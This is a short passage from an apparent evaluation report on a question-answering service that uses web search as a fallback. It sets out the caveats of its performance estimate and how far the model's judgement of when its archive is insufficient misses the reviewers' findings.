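The estimate assumes that web search does equally well on the questions the archive can't answer. Those may be harder, in which case the combined policy would do worse than the table shows. The estimate also reflects two errors in the model's judgement of its own answers. The model flagged the archive as insufficient in 70% of cases, but reviewers found only 51.5% of questions unanswered, so the service would often search the web unnecessarily. And 13% of the failed answers had no such flag, so the service wouldn't search the web for those questions.
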